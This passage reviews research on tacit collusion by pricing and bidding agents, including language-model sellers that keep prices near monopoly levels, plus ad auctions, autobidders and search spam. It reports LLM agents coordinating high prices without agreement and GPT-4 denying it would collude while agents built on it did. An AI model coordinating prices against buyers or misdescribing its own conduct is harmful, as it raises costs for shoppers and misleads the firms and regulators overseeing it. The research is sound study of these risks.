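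Keeping the high price forever is worth

M/n + δ · M/n + δ² · M/n + … = (M/n) / (1 − δ)

Undercutting doesn't pay as long as this is at least M, which means that

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep prices high without an agreement, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and a hundred need 0.99. The threshold rises because, with more sellers, each has a smaller market share to lose by undercutting and can take more of the market from its rivals.

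This is a standard reason to expect competition in crowded markets, but fast software weakens it because a round lasts only as long as rivals take to react. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 0.9997 of a dollar today, so even 3,000 sellers meet the condition if rivals react within a day. If crowded online markets stay competitive, it is more likely because sellers never find a common price, some cuts go unnoticed, or newcomers keep arriving than because sellers are impatient. The condition also shows only that high prices can last, not that they will, since selling at cost forever is also an equilibrium.

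Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a more general version for two sellers whose products differ. If each earns C per round at the high price, N at the competitive price and D in the round when it undercuts, the threshold is

(D − C) / (D − C + ρ · (C − N))

where ρ is the chance that the rival notices the cut. For the humidifier sellers, C is $1,500, N is $1,000 and D is $1,600. If the rival always notices, they need a discount factor of only one sixth. If it notices one cut in ten, they need two thirds.

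### Strategy or faulty learning?

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed that simple programs could reach high prices by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, two of these programs, called Q-learners, repeatedly priced similar products that cost $1 to make. The competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.92. The Q-learners settled above the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both later returned to the high price. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion. Most later experiments use the same market.

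Other economists doubted that the programs had learned to punish each other. A Q-learner tries fewer new actions over time, and if it stops before discovering that undercutting is profitable, it may keep its price high. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin (2023) and by den Boer and colleagues (2022) in which too little exploration produced prices that looked collusive. Shoppers pay the same either way, but the cause affects how long the high price will last. A smarter rival could easily undercut a program that stopped exploring too early, but a credible threat of punishment would deter it.

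In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning programs against each other in all 28 pairings. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller took every sale. After ten million rounds, 25 pairings had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB, which stayed near the highest allowed price when it faced a copy of itself. UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't use its rival's price, so its high prices are hard to explain by a deliberate threat.

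However, when both programs learned only from their own results, the typical pairing took about 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, or 68 years if each program set one price an hour.

The language models that Fish and colleagues tested reached high prices far sooner than that, and their prices depended heavily on how their instructions were worded. All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions added that they should not do anything to undermine profitability. Another reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and the sellers' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version said in all 20 tests that lower prices sell more, so the reminder seems to have shifted their attention to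 something they already knew.

There is better evidence that warnings about price wars affect these agents' prices than that the agents start price wars. When Fish and colleagues planted such warnings in agents' notes, the next price rose by about four cents. Planted advice to undercut lowered it by about the same amount. But when a rival cut its price by ten cents, an agent with the first version of the instructions typically cut its own by only one cent in the next round, and an agent with the second version by about a fifth of a cent. If a rival expected responses this small, they would do little to deter it from undercutting.

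### More sellers and unequal sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested how well high prices last when there are more sellers or the sellers are less alike. Their main agents used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own results, and its instructions gave a discount factor, usually 0.95. A run ended when all the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. They ran each version ten times.

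Two patient agents settled on an average price of $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. The paper compares larger markets with the same $1.47, although that is the competitive price for two sellers only. Solving the model for each number of sellers gives a fairer comparison:

| Patient agents | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for this many sellers | Above that price | Monopoly price |
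|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | $1.92 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | $2.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | $2.05 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | $2.10 |

Three agents charged exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would have charged. Prices fell sharply with a fourth seller, but four agents still charged as far above their competitive price as two did. With five agents, prices never settled, and the table gives the lowest price in the last round, averaged over the runs. These results support the old idea that more sellers means more competition, but less strongly than the paper's percentages suggest.

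Impatience doesn't explain the drop, because Lee's profit calculations for the same market with four sellers imply a threshold of about 0.54, far below the 0.95 in the agents' instructions. The agents with more rivals apparently had trouble coordinating, since they took longer to settle on a price and their written reasoning became more defensive.

Differences between two sellers also lowered prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with one that maximized only immediate profit, the average price was $1.62, or 10% above the competitive level. When only one of two patient agents could see its rival's prices, the average was $1.58, or 7% above. In a typical run of that experiment, the uninformed agent stayed at $1.60 whatever the other did. The informed agent first tried a higher price, got no response, and then settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. The threshold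 formula predicts this result, because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't see.

Fish and colleagues had less success lowering prices by making agents less patient. When they told agents that profit sooner is always better than profit later, the average price hardly changed. The two results are compatible, because even a very patient seller prefers to have its money sooner. Prices fell only when they told agents to ignore the future altogether.

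Prices stayed high even when the two agents used models of different sizes. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter agent settled at $1.78, almost as high as the price two large agents reached, but took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow. By contrast, when a language model was paired with a Q-learner, their prices never settled, and the lower of the two ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

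The title's claim that collusion is fragile looks weaker in a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Two patient agents charged $2.31. Unequal patience reduced the price to $2.00 and unequal data reduced it to $2.09, but both are still above what a monopolist would charge. Two agents instructed to consider only immediate profit charged $1.05, far below the price that would have earned them the most. The model seems to exaggerate whatever its instructions emphasise.

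### What the agent can see

The same language model can also produce high or low prices depending on how a seller connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements in a market with identical products. In one, the agent reads a full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and sets a new price every round. In the other, it reads a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and gives a probability for each possible price. The seller's software then picks prices at random according to those probabilities.

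Buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the first arrangement, and 95% when both used the second.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with differing products and changed one feature of the first arrangement at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full list with a summary, cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Changing all the features together left about an eighth of the original excess. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size.

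The agents' notes fit this explanation. At least 96% of the notes discussed the rival when agents had full lists and could see the rival's prices, compared with at most 6% when they had summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. In the latter case, the agents wrote mainly about which prices had been profitable.

Hiding prices is not a dependable remedy, though. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that had the full list with one that read only a summary and gave probabilities every round. The highest possible price was $0.36, and competition would have produced about $0.13 or less. When the second agent could see its rival's price, the first kept its price at the maximum and the second matched it or went just below, so the market price averaged almost $0.36. When the second agent could not see that price, the average was $0.26, still about twice the competitive level. The second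 agent had learned from its own sales that high prices were working. Each version ran only once, so these results only illustrate what can happen.

Sellers may also have good reason to choose an agent that lowers prices. Over 2,000 rounds against standard learning programs, the agent with summaries earned 71% to 72% of all profits, mostly by undercutting its slower rivals. A firm that chose its software based on those results would make the market more competitive, at least until rival firms bought the same software.

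### When the models come from different companies

Real sellers are likely to use models from several developers. Lee tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. The table shows the share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing that the sellers captured in the last 50 of 200 rounds, averaged over 20 runs.

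| Models running the four sellers | Extra profit captured | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 |

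The GPT sellers did not compete. In most runs, their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers and earned less than they would have under competition, so low profits are not evidence of low prices.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices either. Sellers in mixed markets captured an average of 31% of the extra profit, compared with 40% in single-model markets, and that difference could easily be chance. The apparent exception is the market with one of each model, but its result loses statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. Which models are in the market seems to matter more than how many. Gemini always opened at $3.00, the highest starting price, and markets with Gemini sellers tended to reach higher prices than their other models would have reached alone.

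Lee's results also bear on the dispute about faulty learning. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers newly undercut by a rival lowered their own prices in the next round only about one time in five. Yet a seller that cut its price to $1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit by about 70% in that round. High prices lasted in these markets partly because agents had stopped looking for more profitable ones. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers mistakenly stayed at their opening price of $3.00, where each earned less than half its competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

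The sellers that led prices up did not earn the most. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Gemini sellers kept prices high while their rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers.

### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three ways to bring prices down. Garra gave two agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 the version of the instructions from Fish and colleagues' experiment that had led to higher prices. Without intervention, the agents charged an average of $1.73, compared with a competitive price of $1.47.

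A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average price to $1.58. In another version, the simulation deducted expected damages from the agents' profits. The deduction grew with the estimated chance of detection and with how much each seller had overcharged so far. The agents saw only their reduced profits and showed no clear sign of knowing why they were lower, but their average price fell to $1.51.

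The third intervention added a seller that picked prices at random around the old competitive level. The two agents then charged $1.33, slightly below the competitive price for the new market. A random seller can't learn to follow a high price and doesn't respond to threats. But any additional seller makes a market more competitive, so we can't tell from Garra's experiment how much of the drop came from disrupting coordination. Each version also had only seven runs.

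Instructions worked far better for Keppo and colleagues. When they told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. However, Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a written ban did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. The effect of an instruction depends on the model and the wording. Somebody also has to include the instruction, and a firm that benefits from high prices has little reason to do so. If the sellers share a platform, the platform can also steer buyers towards cheaper offers.

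### Petrol stations and online shops

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024), a study of the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. If the software merely helped a station predict demand, a single adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. The researchers could not observe directly which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices.

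Musolff (2022) found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. Sellers' programs undercut each other for a while, then some raise their prices again to encourage the others to follow. Some of the simulations with language models showed similar cycles, although the Amazon programs followed much simpler rules.

Prices may be high even if only one seller has fast software. Lee cites a study by Brown and MacKay (2023) in which all sellers' prices rose when some could change theirs faster than others. A slow seller gains little from a price cut if a faster rival can respond almost immediately.

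None of these studies is about language models, which companies have only recently begun to use for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite broader evidence that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But those firms may differ from others in many ways, and better predictions of demand could also raise markups.

### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as illegal collusion. Sellers that watch each other's public prices and independently decide not to undercut them have not made an agreement, so Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion". A firm may not know that its agent is keeping prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, although agents based on the same model had kept prices high in their experiments.

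Officials have signalled that ignorance will be a weak defence. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a prosecutor would still have to show that the firms agreed on something.

Prosecutors can build a stronger case when competitors share software, because the competitors may pass information to each other through the company that supplies it. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The department argued that landlords who should have been competing were sharing private data through RealPage and using the results to align their rents. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and would train its models only on private data at least a year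 old. The department published a proposed final judgment in 2026. Such a settlement needs a federal court's approval.

Keppo and colleagues say their results support the theory behind the RealPage case, since prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's. The support is indirect because the experiment hid normally public prices from one seller, whereas the case concerns private data from many landlords. The settlement would also still allow landlords to react to public rents, and in most of these experiments, agents needed only visible prices to keep their own high.

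Lee's results raise a different legal problem. If a court held responsible the seller that led prices up, it could punish the seller that gained least.

### From prices to attention

The threat of retaliation could also restrain agents that compete with content. In the posting contest between two agents, breaking a shared limit of five posts would raise an agent's profit from $45 to about $60 for one day. If both agents then returned permanently to the equilibrium, where each earns $25, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.43. For ten agents limited to one post each, the threshold is 0.83, because an agent that broke the limit could make 21 posts and earn $49 instead of $9. Agents that post every day and expect to continue would easily be patient enough.

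But the other conditions are harder to meet. A price is a single public number, so a rival can see a cut and match it. Content can become more competitive in many ways, and an agent that keeps to a limit on posts can still write more provocative headlines. When a page loses its place in a ranking, its publisher often can't tell whether a rival broke an understanding or the platform changed its ranking function, which means a low ρ in the formula. A newcomer can also open an account and start posting almost for free, which reduces what the existing agents can gain by holding back.

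Experiments have hardly tested whether agents would restrain themselves in this way. In the ranking contests between language models, players edited less over time, but they may have run out of ideas. The pricing experiments suggest that what a platform shows competing agents could matter a great deal. Seeing rivals' results helped pricing agents keep prices high, but agents on a feed can use the same kind of information to copy winning posts.

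Bids for advertising slots are more like prices, since each is a single number that software can adjust every hour. Bidders usually can't see their rivals' bids, but they can learn something about them from what they themselves pay and how often they win.

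## Do bidding agents make advertising dearer or cheaper?

By 2002, advertisers on Overture, a search advertising company that later became part of Yahoo, could set the most they would pay for a click and let a program bid for them. Overture ranked advertisements by bid and charged each advertiser its own bid for every click.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, describe what happened when two such programs bid against each other. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another. Their programs outbid each other a cent at a time until the second advertiser's program bids 61 cents. The first advertiser would lose money by going higher, so its program drops to the minimum, say 5 cents, and keeps second place. The other program now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, so it drops too, and the bids start to climb again.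 On a graph, the bids form a sawtooth pattern. In a year of records from 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets, most keywords showed this pattern most of the time.

With only one slot for sale, the price in this cycle averages about 33 cents, although the losing advertiser would pay up to 60. The programs therefore made advertising cheaper at Overture's expense. They also gave the slot to the advertiser with less to gain from it about half the time, which reduced the other advertiser's exposure.

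### First-price and second-price auctions

Overture ran a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that offers its true value makes no profit, so it has to guess how much less will still win. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. With a single slot, the advertiser in the example can bid its full 80 cents and pay 60. A lower bid would not reduce the price and might lose the slot. A higher bid would change the result only if the rival bid more than 80 cents, and the advertiser would then pay more than the slot is worth to it. Bidding the true value is therefore best whatever the rival does, and neither side gains by raising its bid in small steps.

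Standard auction theory predicts that first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average, because bidders in first-price auctions lower their bids just enough to offset having to pay what they bid. The prediction assumes that bidders maximise profit and have found an equilibrium, and learning programs may do neither.

Search engines later moved to auctions in which each advertiser pays roughly the next-highest bid, and Amazon uses a version of this for sponsored listings. When several slots are for sale, bidding the true value is not always best, because a lower slot may be almost as good and much cheaper. In 2005, after Google and Yahoo changed their rules, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten search phrases about every seven minutes for 12 days. On both sites, the median stay at the top was 14 minutes. Exhausted budgets could explain some of the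 turnover, but *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, which analyses bidding records from two leading search engines, concludes that cycles can occur under either payment rule.

Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price idea to several slots. A VCG auction charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes from the others, so bidding the true value is again the best strategy. Revenue would have been about 7% higher on popular keywords, which had at least ten bidders on average, but a third lower when averaged over all keywords. These estimates may be too low because they treat an advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value. Even so, they give little reason to think ending the cycles would have made every keyword more expensive.

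### How two simple learners kept bids low

In 2019, Google's exchange for display advertising, such as banners on websites, switched from second-price to first-price auctions. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated both formats with two Q-learning programs as bidders. The slot was worth 1 to each program, which could bid any of 19 amounts from 0.05 to 0.95. Each format had 1,000 runs of a million auctions each.

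Competition should push both bids to 0.95, and in the second-price auctions it did. In the first-price auctions, the winning bid averaged only 0.24, so the advertisers kept about three quarters of the slot's value and the platform earned about a quarter of what it earned in the second-price auctions.

These programs were simpler than the Q-learners that kept prices high. They stored one estimate per bid and no record of past auctions, so they could not plan to punish a rival. Their bids stayed low because of how they recovered from each other's experiments:

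1. Both bid 0.30. Each wins half the auctions at a profit of 0.70, which averages 0.35 per auction.
2. One tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65, so it switches to that bid.
3. The other now keeps losing. It tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35.
4. They share the wins again, but each earns only 0.325. This is less than they earned at 0.30, so they start trying lower bids, and with some luck both return to 0.30.

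In a second-price auction, the winning program has no such reason to lower its bid. If it bids 0.80 against a rival's 0.30, it wins every time and pays only 0.30. The rival has to bid at least 0.80 to start winning again. In a first-price auction, the program would pay its full 0.80 and soon learn to bid just above its rival.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. In a second-price auction, bids still rose to the competitive level when the programs started at 0.40 and experimented enough, so the high bids there were not simply a failure to discover low ones. In a first-price run of 100 million auctions where the programs never stopped experimenting, they kept moving among several low bids without settling on one, so the low bids did not depend on experimentation dying out.

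The bids could have fallen much further, since both programs would earn the most if they both bid 0.05. But a bid that low rarely wins while the rival is still trying bids at random, so the program's estimate of that bid's value stays poor. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but low bids returned when the programs gave more weight to future profit.

### What happens when bidders learn the winning bid

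When Google changed auction formats, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated this by letting bidding programs work out, after each auction, what every possible bid would have earned. The programs' bids then rose almost to the competitive level.

This information prevents the fourth step above. A program that bid 0.35 now receives its rival's bid, also 0.35, and can calculate that 0.30 would have won nothing. It then lowers its estimate for 0.30 and no longer tries to return to that bid. Advertisers pay more as a result, and the platform receives the difference.

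In the pricing experiments with language models, by contrast, seeing a rival's price usually helped agents avoid competition. The effect of disclosure depends on how an agent uses the information. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs used the winning bid only to learn what they had missed. A program that remembers past bids could also use it to detect and respond to a rival that breaks an unspoken understanding. Banchio and Skrzypacz therefore warn that disclosure could backfire with more sophisticated bidders, for example by helping them take turns winning at low prices.

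Fish and colleagues ran first-price auctions with language models that did receive this information. Two GPT-4 agents competed for a slot worth the same to both, in 24 runs of 300 auctions. All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. Half the runs also included a reminder that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and the other half a reminder that higher bids win more often.

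With the reminder about lower bids, each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the slot's value per auction, which left the platform with about 77%. With the other reminder, each earned 0.6%, and the platform received almost 99%. Disclosure therefore did not guarantee full competition, and changing one sentence in the instructions made a large difference. But even the less competitive agents paid far more than the two Q-learners that received no such information. These agents were never run without disclosure, so its effect on them is unknown.

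The type of feedback bidders receive can also affect whether bids settle. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) simulated bidding in 10,000 auctions from an exchange's logs, each with three to five bidders and several positions in a video advertising break. Bids cycled in some auctions when the feedback used VCG prices, but in none with the other types of feedback.

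### Do other learners bid as low?

In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced the low first-price bids and then changed the programs' settings. Banchio and Skrzypacz had set the starting estimate of each bid's earnings higher than any bid could earn, so that the programs would try every bid. When Bichler and colleagues started the estimates at zero and kept the rate of experimentation constant, two Q-learners reached the competitive bid. Bids also rose when the programs gave much less weight to the future, or when the two programs had different settings.

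A Q-learner bid competitively against Exp3, a common learning algorithm that chooses bids at random but favours those that have earned more. Most other pairings of standard algorithms also bid competitively, though a few that included a Q-learner bid less. Real advertisers are unlikely to use identical programs with identical starting values, so the case of two Q-learners sharing a slot for a quarter of its value is probably an exception.

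Some theory supports this. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof by Deng and colleagues (2022) that a group of common learning algorithms, including Exp3, reaches the competitive bid in this kind of first-price auction if at least two bidders share the highest value. These algorithms learn to avoid bids that have done poorly on average so far.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove more broadly that when two sellers use programs to set prices, prices must end up near the competitive level if both programs learn to avoid any choice that has almost always done worse than some other choice. Q-learning does not meet this condition, because it will take a poor result now for a better predicted result later. The theorem behind the result applies to any game with a finite number of choices, but it rules out no bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price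 auction, because none of the 19 bids there is worse than another against every possible rival bid.

#### Low bids without collusion

Advertisers can also pay less in first-price auctions if their agents maximise return on investment, which is profit divided by spending. Firms that bid on advertisers' behalf often have this goal. Buying a slot worth $1 for 50 cents gives a return of 100%, and buying it for 25 cents gives 300%, so an agent with this goal will accept winning fewer slots in order to pay less for each one.

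Bichler and colleagues work out the equilibrium for two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a minimum price of 0.05. In a first-price auction, a bidder with a value of 1 should bid about 0.50 to maximise profit but only 0.25 to maximise its return. In a second-price auction, it should bid 1 in either case. When one bidder maximises profit and the other maximises its return, switching from second-price to first-price auctions can cut revenue by 30%. This difference in revenue shrinks as more bidders compete.

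Some exchanges reported lower revenue after switching. But outsiders cannot observe what a slot is worth to each advertiser, so they cannot easily tell whether bids fell because of tacit collusion, a different goal or a weaker market.

### How autobidders can overpay

Most large advertisers let software called an autobidder set their bid for each slot. They give it a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible, and a budget or a required return on spending. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) cites an estimate that autobidders handled more than 80% of online advertising traffic in 2020.

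Many autobidders maximise the total value they win, not profit. A common constraint is that this value must be at least τ times total spending, where τ is the advertiser's target. The constraint applies to the whole campaign, so an autobidder can overpay for one slot if it has saved enough on another.

Suppose τ is 1 and there are two second-price auctions. Slot A is worth 1 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. Slot B is worth 0.01 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. Agent 1 wins slot A for nothing, so it can spend up to 1 elsewhere. It therefore outbids agent 2 for slot B and pays 1. Agent 2 could win slot B only by paying more than the slot is worth to it, which would break its target.

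| | Both agents bid true values | Agent 1 spends its slack |
|---|---|---|
| Value won by agent 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Paid by agent 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value won by agent 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Paid by agent 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Platform's revenue | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total value | 2 | 1.01 |

Agent 1 won slightly more value and met the target, as its owner asked, but the owner's profit fell from 1 to 0.01. Agent 2's owner lost its slot, and nearly all the money went to the platform. A stricter target, such as τ = 2, would have helped both advertisers because agent 1 could not have afforded slot B.

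This example is close to the worst case. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the theory, reports that second-price auctions between such agents achieve at least half the possible value in equilibrium if each agent bids the same multiple of its value for every slot. Some learning rules guarantee at least half even if the bids never settle. These results limit the possible loss but do not measure how much real auctions lose.

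First-price auctions can also lose half the value when every agent maximises value. With a mixture of value and profit maximisers, the loss can reach 54%, with the best achievable value being 2.18 times what the auction delivers. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) extends these limits to a wider range of goals and to agents that keep learning, and proves that well-chosen minimum prices reduce the possible loss. If all the agents maximise value and each minimum is at least 80% of the most the platform could charge, the loss is at most 17%. To set minimum prices this accurately, the platform must know a lot about what each slot is worth to advertisers.

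Modern autobidders can also cycle as Overture's did, but for a different reason. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) describes bidders arranged in a ring, where each one's high bids hold down the next one's. With three bidders, a high bid from the first pushes the second down, the third then rises and pushes the first down, and the bids never settle. With four, they can settle into alternating high and low bids, and their starting positions determine who ends up high. An advertiser's costs can therefore depend on how many others are in the ring, even if it never competes directly with most of them.

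### When bidding agents work together

A large shop may have several advertisements competing for the same slot, and several advertisers may use the same bidding firm. If the agents in such a group bid separately, they push up each other's prices. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple alternative for second-price auctions, in which only the group member that values the slot most bids.

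For instance, suppose a slot is worth 0.90 to one member and 0.80 to another, and the highest outside bid is 0.50. If the members bid their true values separately, the winner pays 0.80. If only the first member bids, it pays 0.50, and the platform earns 0.30 less.

Autobidders in such a group may spend what they save on higher bids. Guan and colleagues analyse a common type of autobidder that raises its bids when it exceeds its return target and lowers them when it falls short. They prove that, in the long run, a group of these agents gets at least as much total value by coordinating as by bidding separately. Part of any gain can come from slots that outside advertisers would otherwise have won, so those advertisers may lose as well as the platform.

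The rule involves a planner that knows every member's value, so the coordination is not tacit. A single advertiser that stops bidding against itself is only managing its own campaigns, but separate advertisers that stopped bidding against each other through a shared bidding firm would look much more like a cartel.

#### Models that bid to answer a question

Language models could also bid for the right to answer a user's question. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which the winning model pays its bid, answers, and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. A model's value for a question is the reward it expects minus its running costs.

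The best model for a question may bid too low, hoping for a larger profit, and lose to a weaker model. In the worst case, this wastes 37% of the value the best model would create. This maximum loss falls to about 18% if the second-best model's value is always at least half of the expected top value. A strong rival keeps the winning bid high, so the platform gets more of the value and models have less room to bid low.

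Competition doesn't have to be close on every question. If at least four models reach 90% of the average top value on nine questions out of ten, the possible loss is about 26%. In auctions that Trivedi and colleagues simulated using data on how well real models answer different prompts, losses were often much smaller than the theoretical limits.

### When cheaper advertising lowers prices

Money that sellers save on advertising can reach shoppers through lower prices, as it did in Zhao and Berman's simulations when many shoppers looked only at the top listing. Sellers that set both bids and prices would like to raise prices when they tacitly cooperate, but they also bid less for ads. Lower bids reduce the cost of each sale, which gives sellers more reason to cut prices and draw in shoppers who would otherwise buy elsewhere. The pressure to cut prices is stronger than the pressure to raise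 them when few shoppers look past the top slot, because sellers would bid heavily for that slot if they were competing.

Suppose two sellers each offer a humidifier that costs $20 to make and sells for $50. Every sale comes through an advertisement that costs the seller $2, and the platform takes a 15% commission. If both sellers' programs learn to bid less, so that advertising costs only 50 cents per sale, each seller could cut its price to $49. Shoppers would save $1, and the sellers would still earn 65 cents more on each sale.

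The platform's income per sale would fall from $9.50 to $7.85, so it would need 21% more sales to earn the same total. In Zhao and Berman's simulations, the extra commission outweighs the lost advertising revenue when many shoppers look only at the top results. Whether it would on a real platform depends on how strongly shoppers respond to lower prices.

In the simulations, a platform that raises the minimum bid to recover its advertising revenue pushes the programs further towards low bids and does not increase its profit. Raising its commission does increase its profit, and still leaves both sellers and shoppers better off than under ordinary competition.

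#### Evidence from Amazon

Zhao and Berman looked for the predicted pattern in Amazon data covering more than 2,000 search phrases and two million products. They estimated how much effort searching took shoppers from how sales changed with a product's position. They estimated how common pricing software was in each product category from how sellers' prices moved together. Heavier use of the software was associated with lower prices where searching took more effort than where it took less.

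This result fits the model but is only a correlation. Both main quantities are estimates, and prices can move together because sellers face the same costs or seasonal demand. Categories where search is harder may also differ in other ways that affect prices. The test compares prices, so it cannot show that lower advertising bids caused the difference.

The simulated auction also differs from Amazon's. Zhao and Berman use a first-price auction because it is easier to analyse, whereas Amazon charges sellers according to the next-highest bid. They do not expect the difference to be crucial. But in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiments, Q-learners kept bids low under first-price rules and bid close to the competitive level under second-price rules, so the payment rule could decide whether sellers have any savings to pass on.

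## How much of this can be seen on search engines and social platforms today?

Advertising auctions record every bid, so Edelman and Ostrovsky could trace the sawtooth pattern at Overture. Competition over content is recorded much less fully. Outsiders can see which pages rank and which posts appear in a feed, but rarely who made them, what they displaced or what their makers were responding to.

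### From keyword stuffing to review spam

Publishers were exploiting ranking functions long before language models could write. Early search engines gave a lot of weight to how often a page used the words in a query, so publishers repeated those words far more than any reader needed, a practice known as keyword stuffing. When search engines began to treat links from other sites as votes for a page, publishers built link farms, which are groups of sites that exist mainly to link to each other or to a customer.

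Spammers still have an incentive to exploit links. The link-sharing site Digg closed its app in March 2026 after bots overran it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). As soon as the test version opened, Digg's staff saw spammers pointing out that Google still gave weight to links from the site.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues measured search spam over time in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024) by tracking the results of 7,392 product searches, from "best headphones" to "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks 200 million popular pages with a simple word-matching formula.

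Bevendorff and colleagues looked for affiliate links, which pay a page's owner a commission when readers click or buy. Honest reviewers can use them too, but a site that ranks high can earn commissions whether or not it has tested anything. The last column of the table covers the sites that appeared most often, which the researchers sorted by hand. "Review farms" are sites that mass-produce low-effort product lists.

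| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Results that were reviews | Frequent sites that were spam or review farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 24% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 45% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 13% |

Google's disadvantage against ChatNoir is smaller than the first column suggests. The searches were for reviews, which often carry affiliate links, and Google found more of them than ChatNoir did. For every 100 reviews, Google returned about 54 pages with affiliate links, ChatNoir about 46, and Bing about 71.

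On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. These averages followed rank almost perfectly, but the same features barely predicted the rank of any single page. The top results were therefore more commercial and more heavily optimised as a group, but the study cannot show whether optimisation caused their higher rank.

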